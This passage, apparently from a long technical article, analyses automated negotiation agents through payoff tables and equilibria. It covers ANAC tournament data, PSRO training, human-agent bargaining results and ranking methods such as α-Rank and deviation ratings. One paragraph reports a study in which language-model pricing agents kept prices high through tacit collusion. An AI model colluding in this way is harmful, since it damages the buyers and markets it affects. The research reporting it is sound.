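| PonPoko, Atlas3 | MiCRO (0.8380) | PonPoko (0.8302) | 0.0078 |
| Atlas3, Atlas3 | AgreeableAgent (0.9945) | PonPoko (0.9526) | 0.0419 |

They report two pure equilibria, one in which all three players choose MiCRO and earn 0.837 each, and one in which all three choose PonPoko and earn 0.746 each. They prefer the first because everyone is better off in it. If all three chose Atlas3, they would earn even more, 0.851 each, but any one of them could get 0.994 by switching to AgreeableAgent, so this is not an equilibrium.

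### How firm are the two equilibria?

The published standard errors of the overall means give a rough estimate of the error in each payoff. If each mean comes from 4,500 results, single results have a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.27. The standard error is then 0.012 to 0.016 for an average over 300 sessions, and about 0.02 for the difference between two such averages. With a single run of 60 sessions per group, the standard error of each payoff would be about 0.03.

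Even the lower estimate may be somewhat too high for these ten scenarios, because every payoff covers the same scenarios and roles in equal numbers, which removes part of the variation. That estimate would be too low for a claim about three-party negotiation in general, because the claim would rest on only ten independent scenarios.

The MiCRO equilibrium looks safe within this set because the best deviation from it loses 0.078, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. The PonPoko equilibrium depends on a gap of 0.0025, about an eighth of that standard error, so new sessions could easily remove it.

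An equilibrium could also appear in which the three players choose MiCRO, PonPoko and AgreeableAgent. The players using MiCRO and AgreeableAgent are already playing their best responses. The player using PonPoko earns 0.8059 but would earn 0.8068 with MiCRO, so the profile falls short of equilibrium by 0.0009. This equilibrium would be very different from the other two, with payoffs ranging from 0.70 for AgreeableAgent to 0.84 for MiCRO.

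These two small gaps also determine where the switching would end. If MiCRO were slightly better than PonPoko against two PonPokos, a player would leave the PonPoko equilibrium for MiCRO, and one of the remaining PonPoko players would then switch to AgreeableAgent, producing the mixed group just described. If the gap of 0.0009 is real, the last PonPoko player then switches to MiCRO, the AgreeableAgent player follows, and everyone ends up with MiCRO. If the gap is due to sampling error, the switching could stop at the mixed group.

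MiCRO is a best response to only four of the ten pairs of opponents. A dominant agent would be a best response to all ten, so MiCRO does not meet the first part of Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues' description, "strategically dominant or at least highly competitive". Against one MiCRO and one PonPoko, it is the worst of the four choices, scoring 0.631 compared with 0.701 for AgreeableAgent. The count of four is uncertain because three of the ten best responses lead the second-best choice by 0.0025 or less. If the second-best choice were best in those three cases, MiCRO would be the best response to five pairs.

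MiCRO's poor result in that combination probably comes from the min rule, which lets the slowest party delay everyone else. In a group of two MiCROs and one PonPoko, all three earn less than 0.64, well below what they would earn in either reported equilibrium. Suppose a player expects the other two to choose independently between MiCRO and PonPoko, with the same probabilities. MiCRO is then that player's best choice only if the probability that each of the others chooses it is above a threshold of just over one half. In the 2022 data, where the alternative was SuperAgent, the threshold was 34 per cent.

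### Choosing the comparison agents

Using each year's winner as an opponent is better than picking opponents freely, because the designer doesn't control who won. But winners are chosen for their high average against a mixed field. An equilibrium fails if even one agent does better against its agents than they do, and that agent may have a low average. In 2022, the best response to the official winner was SmartAgent, which came last in the rerun and would not have been on a list of past winners.

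One simple check is to repeat the analysis leaving out some of the comparison agents. For three-party MiCRO, the published payoffs allow this without new negotiation sessions. When payoffs are averaged as in the original ranking, MiCRO comes first in all six smaller fields that contain it and at least one rival, so its first place doesn't depend on including a particular weak opponent. The check doesn't test the MiCRO equilibrium, however, because only adding new agents can upset it.

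An analyst can test whether a fifth agent would break the MiCRO equilibrium by running only the sessions in which that agent meets two copies of MiCRO. This takes 60 sessions for each run of the schedule, so it would be feasible to test every three-party entry from 2015 to 2018 that still runs. An agent that makes decoy offers would also be worth adding, because its author would be trying to break the equilibrium rather than win a tournament. Designers could also fix the list of agents and the number of repetitions before running any sessions, exclude the opponents used for tuning from the final test, and publish every payoff, as Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues did.

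Even with a better list of agents, the results would still depend on the choice of scenarios. In the MiCRO equilibrium, the three players' utilities add up to 2.51 on average, out of a maximum of 3, whereas they would add up to 1 if the players were dividing a fixed sum. The parties in these ten scenarios therefore seldom have to give up much to reach a deal. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues call for more adversarial benchmarks. The MiCRO equilibrium would need to be tested again on those, because waiting for the slowest party is riskier when deals are hard to find.

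## Trained negotiators and language models as the strategy set

An equilibrium among ANAC entries can fail once somebody writes a new agent. An analyst can have a program create that agent instead of waiting for somebody to write it. Wellman and colleagues describe an early case from 2006, in which a team studying auctions ran a genetic search for the bidding strategy that earned the most against the equilibrium of its empirical game. One of the most popular versions of this approach is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which researchers at DeepMind published in 2017. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing moves, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a best response.

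### The loop

1. Start with a short list of agents, perhaps just one that makes random offers, and simulate sessions to fill the payoff table.
2. Solve the table, for instance for a Nash equilibrium.
3. For each player, train a new agent against opponents drawn from the other player's equilibrium mixture.
4. If the new agent earns no more than the equilibrium payoff, stop. Otherwise add it to the list, simulate the missing cells and go back to step 2.

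The opponents in step 3 do not change while the new agent trains. Only one agent is learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) can handle the training.

The new agent's gain over the equilibrium payoff is also a lower bound on the equilibrium's regret in the underlying game, so a gain of 0.05 means the regret is at least 0.05. If the agent gains nothing, either no better agent exists or the training was too weak to find one, and the loop provides no way to tell which.

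### One round by hand

Suppose two agents have to split €10. Each demands a whole number of euros at the same time. If the demands add up to €10 or less, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

The list starts with one agent, which always asks for €2. The best response to it is to ask for €8. Adding that agent gives this table, with the row agent's payoff in each cell:

| | Asks for €2 | Asks for €8 |
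|---|---|---|
| Asks for €2 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks for €8 | 8 | 0 |

If the opponent asks for €8 with probability *p*, asking for €2 earns €2 and asking for €8 earns €8(1 − *p*) on average. The two payoffs are equal when *p* is 3/4, so in the symmetric equilibrium both players ask for €8 three times in four and earn €2 on average.

The next step is to look for a best response to that mixture. A demand between €3 and €8 succeeds only when the opponent asks for €2, which happens one time in four, so it earns at most €2 on average. Higher demands always fail, and lower ones earn no more than €2. No demand averages more than €2, so the loop stops.

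The PSRO loop has found an equilibrium of the whole game, with all eleven possible demands allowed, but it is a poor one in which 56 per cent of sessions end without a deal. Both players asking for €5 is also an equilibrium, and the loop would have found it at once if the first agent had asked for €5. PSRO helps with the problem of missing agents but not with the problem of several equilibria, which is common in bargaining.

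One response is to change what step 2 computes. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) tests solvers based on the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over no deal. It compares solvers on Colored Trails, a three-player trading game. Ranked by how close their trained agents came to efficient outcomes, five of the top six solvers were bargaining-based.

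### Training agents for Deal or No Deal

The main experiment used Deal or No Deal, a game that many AI studies use. Two sides divide five to seven items (books, hats and basketballs). Each side has private values for the items, which total 10 for the whole pool, and at least one type of item is worth something to both. The sides take turns proposing a split, for up to ten turns, and both get zero if they reach no deal. The first player can face about 13 trillion distinguishable situations, so nobody could list all the strategies.

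Li, Lanctot and colleagues combined PSRO with a search procedure like the one in the Go program AlphaZero. Before each move, the agent simulates many possible continuations. One neural network suggests moves worth exploring, and another estimates how good a position is. A third estimates the opponent's private values from the play so far, because an exact calculation is usually too slow in large games. In tests against three fixed opponents, these estimates of private values eventually worked about as well as the exact calculation.

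The researchers had 16 solvers for step 2 and four quantities for the search to maximise, such as the agent's own payoff or the product of both sides' payoffs. They trained more than 100 agents from these combinations. Each human participant could play only five matches, so the researchers picked five agents. They simulated matches between the PSRO agents to build a payoff table, and used it to choose the two agents that earned most, the one with the highest combined payoff and the one with the most equal payoffs. The fifth was a reinforcement learner trained against itself, without PSRO.

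Three of the four PSRO agents came from runs that used correlated equilibrium in step 2 instead of Nash equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium is a looser concept that lets the players' choices depend on a shared signal. The fourth agent, the cooperative one, came from a run that used a uniform mixture of all earlier agents.

### Results with human partners

Participants earned real money for each point. In the table, the first row comes from 483 games between two people, and the other rows come from 547 games between a person and an agent.

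| Partner | Person earned | Partner earned | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Self-trained learner | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive agent 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive agent 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

The two agents chosen for earning the most against other agents earned the least with people. Each agent played about 110 games, so the differences between the agents' own earnings are only suggestive, but the result does not support the idea that success in the table, which had no column for human behaviour, carries over to human partners.

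Li, Lanctot and colleagues emphasise the fair agent, the only one whose combined payoff with people was comparable to that of two people bargaining with each other. The fair agent is less attractive as a representative, because it earned 5.98 for its own side, while people bargaining for themselves with other people earned 6.93, a difference of about three standard errors.

The self-trained learner earned the most from people, though its lead over the cooperative agent is within the sampling error. It did badly against other agents. The product of the two sides' average payoffs was 38.12 with people and 23.48 without them. If the second figure comes from self-play, as it appears to, each copy earned about 4.85, compared with 6.67 when the cooperative agent played itself. The better choice therefore depends on whether the other side is a person or a program.

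A later study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), compared 216 people, several language models and custom-built Bayesian agents in the same multi-player bargaining games. The Bayesian agents got the highest surplus by making aggressive proposals that others often rejected. People and language models did about equally well, but each played in groups of their own kind, so that comparison covers only the diagonal of a payoff table.

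### Comparing training methods

Training the same algorithm twice can produce two agents with different habits, such as conventions about who gives way first. Li and Wellman therefore treated each algorithm as a single strategy. They ran 14 training algorithms ten times each, added three simple rule-based agents, and had every agent play every other one 20,000 times at Deal or No Deal. They then resampled the training runs to produce a million payoff tables.

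They calculated each method's regret against the equilibrium mixture that spreads probability most evenly across the methods in the table, and did this for two versions of the game. The first version has ten rounds and no penalty for delay. The second has up to 30 rounds, a deal loses 6.5 per cent of its value per round, and the session has a 12.5 per cent chance of ending after each round.

| Method | Regret, no delay cost | Mean score | Regret, with delay cost | Mean score |
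|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with search | 0.002 | 6.158 | 0.000 | 6.147 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.977 | 0.045 | 6.121 |
| PSRO | 0.417 | 5.904 | 0.488 | 5.688 |
| Independent PPO with search | 0.480 | 6.088 | 0.450 | 5.820 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.116 | 5.804 | 0.360 | 5.864 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.017 | 4.542 | 2.685 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 3.773 | 1.918 | 4.352 |
| Random moves | 4.274 | 2.391 | 4.161 | 2.370 |

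R-NaD is a self-play method that earlier reached human level at the board game Stratego. Independent PPO trains two standard learners side by side, and Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to respond to partners of varying skill. "With search" means the agent also looks ahead while it plays.

The same four methods have the lowest regret in both games, in the same order. The mean scores are less consistent. Without a delay cost, Independent PPO with search has the third-highest mean score of the 17 methods but only the eighth-lowest regret, because part of its score comes from weak opponents that are not in the equilibrium mixture. Tough, which never accepts an offer, does tolerably well without a delay cost but has higher regret than random moves when there is one.

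PSRO ranked seventh on regret in the first game and tenth in the second. The comparison is not quite fair, since three of the top four methods search during play and the PSRO agents did not. Among the nine trained methods without search, PSRO ranked third and sixth. Li and Wellman also found that PSRO was sometimes the best response to itself, a pattern they associate with agents that adapt too closely to their own training partners. PSRO trains against a growing list of opponents, which is supposed to prevent this.

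### From trained agents to language models

Language models have since taken over parts of the loop. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) translated dialogues into games that an equilibrium solver could handle, then used the solutions to guide what a language model said. This improved the model's output in three kinds of dialogue. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) changes step 3 of PSRO by having a language model write the new agent as a program that people can read.

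Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to specialize in negotiation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, trained on the economic value of its deals, that earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also did well against stronger opponents that were not used in its training. It is an obvious candidate to add to a table of language models, but its high average reward doesn't show whether it would be an equilibrium choice.

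### Payoff tables with language models

Few studies have built such tables for bargaining. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues used the design closest to the trained-agent work. They had language models divide a set of items that each side values differently, as in Deal or No Deal, and treated the choice of model as the strategy in the empirical game. They then estimated the payoffs between the models and computed equilibria.

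The table looks the same as one for competition entries, with a model's name on each row and column. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has one for six models in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by behaving selfishly but all would do better by cooperating. Such a table can be uninformative, as in the plain one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where all six models always defected and earned 1 each, so every cell is the same and every profile is an equilibrium.

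*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) has the largest set of payoff tables. It uses about 80,000 games that 13 language models played in *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of two-player economic games conducted in words. The games involve dividing a sum, a sale between a buyer and a seller, or persuasion. The paper sorts them into 28 "markets", which differ in what the sides know, how they may communicate and how long they have. Each market has a table with separate payoffs for the two sides, so the analysis does not require models to play each role equally often.

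The study examines what happens when a developer releases another model and a regulator chooses the market with the fairest or most efficient equilibrium. In one bargaining example, the two sides earn 0.49 and 0.50 when four models are available. A fifth model would make the outcome less fair under the current rules, so the regulator changes them. Nobody uses the fifth model in the new equilibrium, but the payoffs change to 0.52 and 0.46.

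The regulator is essential to this result because, in a single fixed payoff table, any equilibrium in which nobody uses the new model was already an equilibrium before the model's release.

Shapira and colleagues found many cases where releasing a new model helped one side and hurt the other. In 25.0 per cent of those cases in bargaining and 12.8 per cent in buyer–seller negotiation, a regulator who wanted fairness changed the rules even though neither side used the new model. Letting the regulator ban one model raised these figures to 40.6 and 23.3 per cent.

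The percentages are probably less certain than they look. If the games are spread evenly over 28 markets and 169 pairings, each pairing has about 17 games per market. If single results have a standard deviation of 0.2, each payoff has a standard error of about 0.05, unless the estimates pool information across pairings or markets. That error is larger than the shifts of 0.03 and 0.04 in the example. The analysis makes more than 50,000 release comparisons, but these reuse the same few thousand payoffs, since 13 models allow about that many ways to pick one newcomer and a set of existing models. The mechanism is sound, but sampling error alone could make a regulator switch markets, and it may explain some of the measured cases.

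### The prompt is part of the agent

A competition entry is a fixed program, whereas a language model negotiates according to a prompt that describes the scenario, the side's preferences and often how to bargain. The agent is therefore the model and the prompt together. A player who can't gain by switching models may still gain by rewriting the prompt, and a payoff table with only one prompt per model won't show that gain.

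A prompt can also include past sessions. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied sellers that set prices repeatedly and could keep them high by tacit cooperation. Language models given a more cooperative history before the game tended to maintain or restore high prices, even after being exploited by a rival. Each strategy in the study's empirical game combines a starting policy with a rule for adapting it. Analysts could define negotiation agents the same way.

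Not every prompt change improves the outcome, however. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over ten contract terms for a car, such as price, delivery and warranty. In one experiment, the prompt required each agent to name a concession and a demand to make in return before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

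### Roles set in words

The same study shows that one model can behave very differently as a buyer and as a seller. The researchers ran 100 sessions in each of four conditions, telling the buyer, the seller, both or neither what the other side cared about most. The models picked up this information early and accurately. But sellers were generally more accommodating, and when only the seller had the information, it used it to accommodate the buyer, which raised the buyer's utility and lowered its own.

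A language model has learned from many texts how salespeople talk to customers, so when it is given the role of seller, it may imitate them even if this lowers its owner's payoff. A conventional agent acts on its utility function and may never process the word "seller". Cosentino and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the role's name, since their buyers and sellers also had different price ranges and preferences. An analyst could test it by keeping the utility functions and renaming the sides "party A" and "party B". If the payoffs change, the scenario description should include the role's name.

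The result may also depend on the set-up, because the reservation value was the utility of the worst possible contract. Almost any deal was therefore better than no deal, and an accommodating seller risked little. The final deals also depended much more on the first price that either side named than on what the sides valued. Experiments used to build a payoff table for such models should therefore have each side open equally often and record who opened.

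### New versions and the cost of sessions

The ANAC agents of 2011 still behave as they did then, apart from differences in hardware. But a company can update or withdraw a language model at any time, and all payoffs in its row and column then come from a version that is no longer available. The payoffs can change a lot. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, and finds that more capable models increase the total value of deals but also take more from weaker opponents. Upgrading one model can therefore lower the payoff of an unchanged opponent. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because an analyst can keep the exact version.

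Each session also costs money. Li and Wellman needed 578 million sessions, 20,000 for each of 28,900 pairings of trained agents. With language models at one cent per session, that would have cost about $5.8 million. A smaller table of eight models, with 1,000 sessions for each of the 64 assignments of models to the two roles, would cost $6,400 at ten cents per session. Trying ten prompts for each model would expand the table to 80 agents and raise the cost to $640,000.

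A full table of models and prompts is therefore rarely affordable, but PSRO doesn't require one. An analyst can solve the table of eight, search for a prompt that earns more against the equilibrium mixture, and pay for a full row only if the search finds one. If the equilibrium uses two models, testing a candidate prompt in both roles against each of them takes 4,000 sessions, or $400.

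## What an equilibrium verdict assumes, compared with other rankings

Testing a new prompt or program against an equilibrium mixture is worthwhile only if real opponents are likely to choose the agents in that mixture. According to De Jonge, the tournament score is the right guide when the opponent picks its agent uniformly at random from the pool, and an equilibrium is the right guide when both players are rational and know the payoff table.

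The first half takes one line to prove. When the opponent picks each of *n* agents with probability 1/*n*, choosing agent *i* earns on average

Σⱼ (1/*n*) × *U*(*i*, *j*)

which is the mean of *i*'s row, in other words its tournament score with self-play included. The tournament winner is therefore the best response to a random opponent.

The second half needs one more assumption, because an equilibrium requires each player's belief about the opponent to be correct. In the four-agent table, dominance ensures this by eliminating every agent except IlPadrino. In the 2022 payoffs, eight of the 19 agents, including last-placed SmartAgent, are a best response to some agent. A rational player could choose any of the eight, given a suitable belief about the opponent, so a player can't infer from rationality alone whether the other side will pick MiCRO or SuperAgent.

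### How rational the opponent has to be

Most opponents probably fall between the two cases. Suppose the opponent chooses MiCRO with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all 19 agents. At ε = 0, MiCRO earns 0.820 and ChargingBoul 0.764. At ε = 1, MiCRO earns 0.649 and ChargingBoul 0.743. MiCRO is the best choice until ε reaches about 37 per cent, and ChargingBoul is above that. If the opponent chooses SuperAgent instead of MiCRO with probability 1 − ε, SuperAgent remains the best response until ε reaches about 81 per cent.

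De Jonge objects that equilibrium analysis assumes a high degree of rationality. These figures suggest that the best response stays the same even when the opponent is fairly erratic. An agent also needs a reason to expect its opponent to use MiCRO, and that requirement is harder to meet.

A very cautious player might instead prepare for the worst opponent by choosing the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff, known as the maximin strategy. Among the 2022 agents, this is RGAgent, which averages at least 0.465 against every opponent, while MiCRO's average can fall to 0.104. But Wellman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the worst case unless one side's gain is the other's loss, because opponents normally pursue their own interests rather than try to harm the player.

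### Four more objections to equilibrium

De Jonge also points out that an equilibrium does not determine a second place. This is a problem for organisers who have to award several prizes, but hardly for a firm that needs only one agent.

A game can also have more than one equilibrium. In 2022, payoff and safety both favour MiCRO, but in other cases they can favour different equilibria, and then the table alone doesn't determine which one to choose.

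A mixed equilibrium may give players more than a pure one. For example, three agents might exploit each other in a circle, each earning 0.9 against one rival, 0.4 against the other and 0.5 against itself. A fourth, cautious agent earns 0.5 against everyone, including itself, and the other three earn 0.3 against it. Both players choosing the cautious agent is a pure equilibrium in which each earns 0.5. Both choosing among the other three with equal probability is also an equilibrium, and each then earns 0.6 on average. In 2022, however, the pure equilibria gave the highest payoffs.

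Estimating an equilibrium generally takes more data than estimating an average, but this last objection matters little when the margin is as wide as MiCRO's.

### How both measures depend on the pool

Renting filtered the existing sessions to score all 524,268 tournaments that could be formed from two or more of the 19 agents. Every agent won at least one. ChargingBoul won about 179,000 (34 per cent), LuckyAgent2022 about 127,000 and SuperAgent about 90,000, while GEAAgent won 50. The method assumes that no agent changes its behaviour according to who else has entered, which Renting believed was true of these agents.

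MiCRO won only about 2,000 of the possible groups. About 97 per cent of all possible groups contain at least one of the five stubborn agents that MiCRO does badly against, so the number of wins mostly measures how well an agent performs when at least one agent in the group refuses to concede.

A new entrant shifts every tournament score a little, but it affects a pure equilibrium only if it earns more against the equilibrium agent than that agent earns against itself. A hundred weak agents could therefore change the tournament winner without upsetting the equilibrium in which both players choose MiCRO. An entrant that earned 0.83 against MiCRO and 0.30 against everyone else would upset it, even though its tournament score would be about 0.33, far behind SmartAgent. The regret of the MiCRO profile would then be only 0.01, which is a good reason to report regret as well as whether a profile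 is an equilibrium.

### Removing the weakest agent and starting again

De Jonge proposes a ranking that lies between the two approaches. Sequential elimination removes the agent with the lowest tournament score, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats this until one agent is left. In the four-agent table it goes like this:

| Round | MegaBarter3000 | IlPadrino | CrazyAgent | RandomAgent | Eliminated |
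|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.508 | 0.320 | 0.275 | RandomAgent |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.643 | 0.310 | – | CrazyAgent |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.865 | – | – | MegaBarter3000 |

IlPadrino wins, and the order of elimination gives a complete ranking. The idea is that people stop using agents that do badly, so doing well against those agents should count for less. De Jonge knew of no earlier use of this ranking in negotiation research. The elimination ranking by Song and colleagues instead removed the agents in the stable set first.

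Sequential elimination on the 2022 payoffs ranks MiCRO first, ChargingBoul second and SuperAgent third. MiCRO starts in tenth place and is seventh when ten agents remain, then rises to fourth of nine when ProcrastinAgent is eliminated. If the scores exclude self-play, MiCRO still finishes first, but ChargingBoul drops to fifth.

The method can also eliminate the right agent too early, because each round still averages over the remaining agents. If seven copies of RandomAgent joined the four-agent tournament, IlPadrino would have the lowest score, 0.263, and be eliminated first, even though both players choosing IlPadrino would still be the only equilibrium.

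### Which agents spread through a population

Replicator dynamics replaces elimination with gradual growth and decline. Suppose every firm in a population uses either MiCRO or SuperAgent. If 40 per cent use MiCRO, it earns 0.722 and SuperAgent earns 0.703, so MiCRO spreads until every firm uses it. If 30 per cent use MiCRO, it earns 0.706 and SuperAgent earns 0.719, so MiCRO dies out. The mixed equilibrium, where 34 per cent use MiCRO, separates these two outcomes, and the population moves away from it after any small disturbance.

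MiCRO and SuperAgent are both evolutionarily stable, meaning that if most firms use one of them, a small group using any other agent would earn less and disappear. Firms only have to notice which agents earn more and copy them, without reasoning about their opponents. The outcome then depends on which agents were popular at the start.

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, removed that dependence on the starting point. In their model, each player in the game stands for a population whose members all use the same agent. Occasionally one member tries a different agent. The others may copy it, more readily if it earns more, until it has either taken over the population or vanished. If the new agent earns *d* more than the old one and the population has *m* members, the probability of a takeover is

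(1 − e^(−*αd*)) / (1 − e^(−*mαd*))

These probabilities determine how the populations move from profile to profile. The ranking orders profiles by the share of time the populations spend in each over the long run.

The parameter *α* sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. In a population of 50 SuperAgent users whose opponents all use MiCRO, a user who switches to MiCRO gains 0.213. The probability that one user's switch spreads to the whole population is about 3 per cent if *α* is 0.1 and 88 per cent if *α* is 10. For a switch that gained nothing, it would be 2 per cent. Renting tried α-Rank on the 2022 data and rejected it because the ranking was too sensitive to *α*. Wellman and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to try a range of values until the ranking stops changing.

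When *α* is very large, MiCRO ranks above SuperAgent on the 2022 payoffs. The populations can leave the SuperAgent equilibrium if one of them switches to DreamTeam109Agent, which lowers its payoff by 0.023. The other population then gains by switching to MiCRO, and the first gains by following. Returning to the SuperAgent equilibrium requires switches that lose at least 0.062 in total, so it happens far less often. This is a reason to prefer MiCRO that doesn't rely on its higher payoff.

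α-Rank also has a simpler version for symmetric games, with one population, which is less suitable for negotiation. It compares what two agents earn when they meet each other. MiCRO comes first here too, since it earns more than its opponent in all 18 pairings. But SmartAgent earns more than its opponent in 17 of 18, although three of those leads are within the sampling error. A population of ChargingBoul users, who earn 0.809 each, would tend to give way to SmartAgent users, who would then earn 0.219 each.

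Ranking agents by comparing the two sides' results suits chess, but not a player who only wants a good deal. Elo ratings, which chess players use, have the same weakness if the analyst counts the agent with the higher utility as the winner. Renting instead rejected Elo ratings because they assume that an agent that beats a stronger one will also beat a weaker one, and because copies of an agent can distort them.

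Voting methods combine many comparisons into one order but ignore the size of each difference. Sometimes this has little effect on the ranking. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which reports on a contest between language-model agents, Elo and three voting methods produced the same top three.

### Ranking agents by their regret against an equilibrium

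An equilibrium can also be used as a benchmark to rank the agents outside it. The regret of agent *i* against an equilibrium is the equilibrium payoff minus what *i* earns when the opponent plays its part of that equilibrium. Agents in the equilibrium have zero regret, and higher regret means a lower rank. Luo and colleagues report regret alongside the average score, which they describe as reflecting a naive belief about opponents. They note that high regret can mean either that an agent fails to cooperate or that others can exploit it.

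The difficulty is choosing the equilibrium. The table uses the two pure equilibria of 2022:

| Agent | Tournament place | Sequential elimination | Regret against MiCRO | Regret against SuperAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 4 | 0.197 | 0.023 |
| SuperAgent | 4 | 3 | 0.213 | 0 |
| RGAgent | 5 | 8 | 0.229 | 0.148 |
| MiCRO | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.110 |
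| ProcrastinAgent | 11 | 10 | 0.735 | 0.079 |
| AgentFish | 16 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.258 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 19 | 0.639 | 0.275 |

Of the 19 agents, ProcrastinAgent has the fourth-lowest regret against SuperAgent but the highest against MiCRO. AgentFish has the fourth-lowest against MiCRO but ranks 17th against SuperAgent. ChargingBoul ranks second against one and fifth against the other, which supports the earlier impression that it is a safe choice when a player can't tell which equilibrium to expect.

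Li and Wellman acknowledge this sensitivity and reduce it by choosing the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, a practice known as Nash averaging. They add that an analyst who has reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents instead. A firm with records of its suppliers' software could do this and would have little need for an equilibrium.

### Ratings for games with common interests

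Nash averaging originally applied only to zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and all equilibria have the same value. The method in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) finds a separate set of winners for each context, which would be useful for scenarios with different degrees of conflict. But its underlying game is still zero-sum, so it can't represent deals that benefit both sides.

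*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the restriction by using coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal assigns each player an agent. Each player decides whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and none would gain by always using the same agent instead. An agent's deviation rating is what a player would gain by always using that agent, so it is never above zero.

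There are usually many of these equilibria. The method chooses one that minimizes the largest gain, fixes the rating of the agents with that gain, and repeats the procedure for the rest. The ratings are unique, and ordinary linear programming can calculate them. Adding copies of an agent, such as seven copies of RandomAgent, would not change any rating.

Marris and colleagues tested the ratings in a simulation that started with eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the worst-rated quarter with new ones. Deviation ratings brought the strategies closer to equilibrium both in a zero-sum game and in one that was not zero-sum, while average scores did so only in the zero-sum game.

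Equilibrium ratings are less helpful for choosing a negotiation agent. With only MiCRO and SuperAgent available, the signal assigns both players MiCRO 34 per cent of the time and SuperAgent otherwise, and both agents get a rating of −0.073. Such ties are typical. When Marris and colleagues rated language models on a benchmark with 18 tasks, four models shared first place because each was strongest at something different.

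The four-agent table gives an odder result. The signal assigns both players IlPadrino 58 per cent of the time and RandomAgent 42 per cent. A player who follows it earns about 0.59, while one who always uses IlPadrino or MegaBarter3000 earns about 0.51. IlPadrino and MegaBarter3000, the tournament winner, therefore tie at about −0.08, ahead of CrazyAgent (−0.31) and RandomAgent (−0.33). But a player assigned RandomAgent would earn more by ignoring the signal and using MegaBarter3000, which earns 0.90 against RandomAgent, while RandomAgent earns 0.28 against itself.

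Renting had already rejected an earlier rating based on correlated equilibria because negotiators may have no shared signal to follow. The same objection applies to deviation ratings. They would protect a competition against duplicate entries, but two firms that choose their software separately can't use the equilibrium these ratings are based on.

### Stable choices and joint benefit

Most of these rankings reward what an agent earns for its own side. An agent can therefore rank highly while leaving its opponents with poor deals, or with none. Renting's figures for the 2022 tournament show how much the agents differ:

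| Agent | Own utility | Opponent's utility | Joint utility | Sessions ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent007 | 0.660 | 0.851 | 1.511 | 99.0% |
| AgentFish | 0.590 | 0.911 | 1.501 | 99.7% |
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 | 0.696 | 1.435 | 89.1% |
| SuperAgent | 0.721 | 0.595 | 1.316 | 81.2% |
| MiCRO | 0.640 | 0.515 | 1.155 | 70.9% |
| SmartAgent | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.913 | 57.4% |

Across sessions against the whole field, MiCRO, the better equilibrium choice, ranks 15th of 19 on joint utility and fails to reach a deal in nearly three sessions out of ten. In the equilibrium, however, MiCRO negotiates only with itself, and two MiCRO agents get a joint utility of 1.640. Of the 190 possible pairings, only RGAgent with Agent007 does better, at 1.644, and that difference is within the sampling error.

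The objection is stronger for the other equilibrium. Two SuperAgents earn 1.534 together, less than two ChargingBouls (1.618) or two RGAgents (1.634).

Agent007 had the highest joint utility in the tournament, but it isn't a stable choice. Two players who both used it would earn 0.791 each, but one of them could switch to ProcrastinAgent and earn 0.995, leaving the other with 0.393. Their joint utility would fall from 1.582 to 1.388.

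Even if everyone would eventually be better off with MiCRO, the first firms to adopt it would leave their opponents worse off. In the 2022 field, opponents earned 0.696 on average against ChargingBoul and 0.515 against MiCRO. A marketplace operator who wants more deals would therefore have reason to discourage MiCRO while few firms use it and to encourage it once most do.
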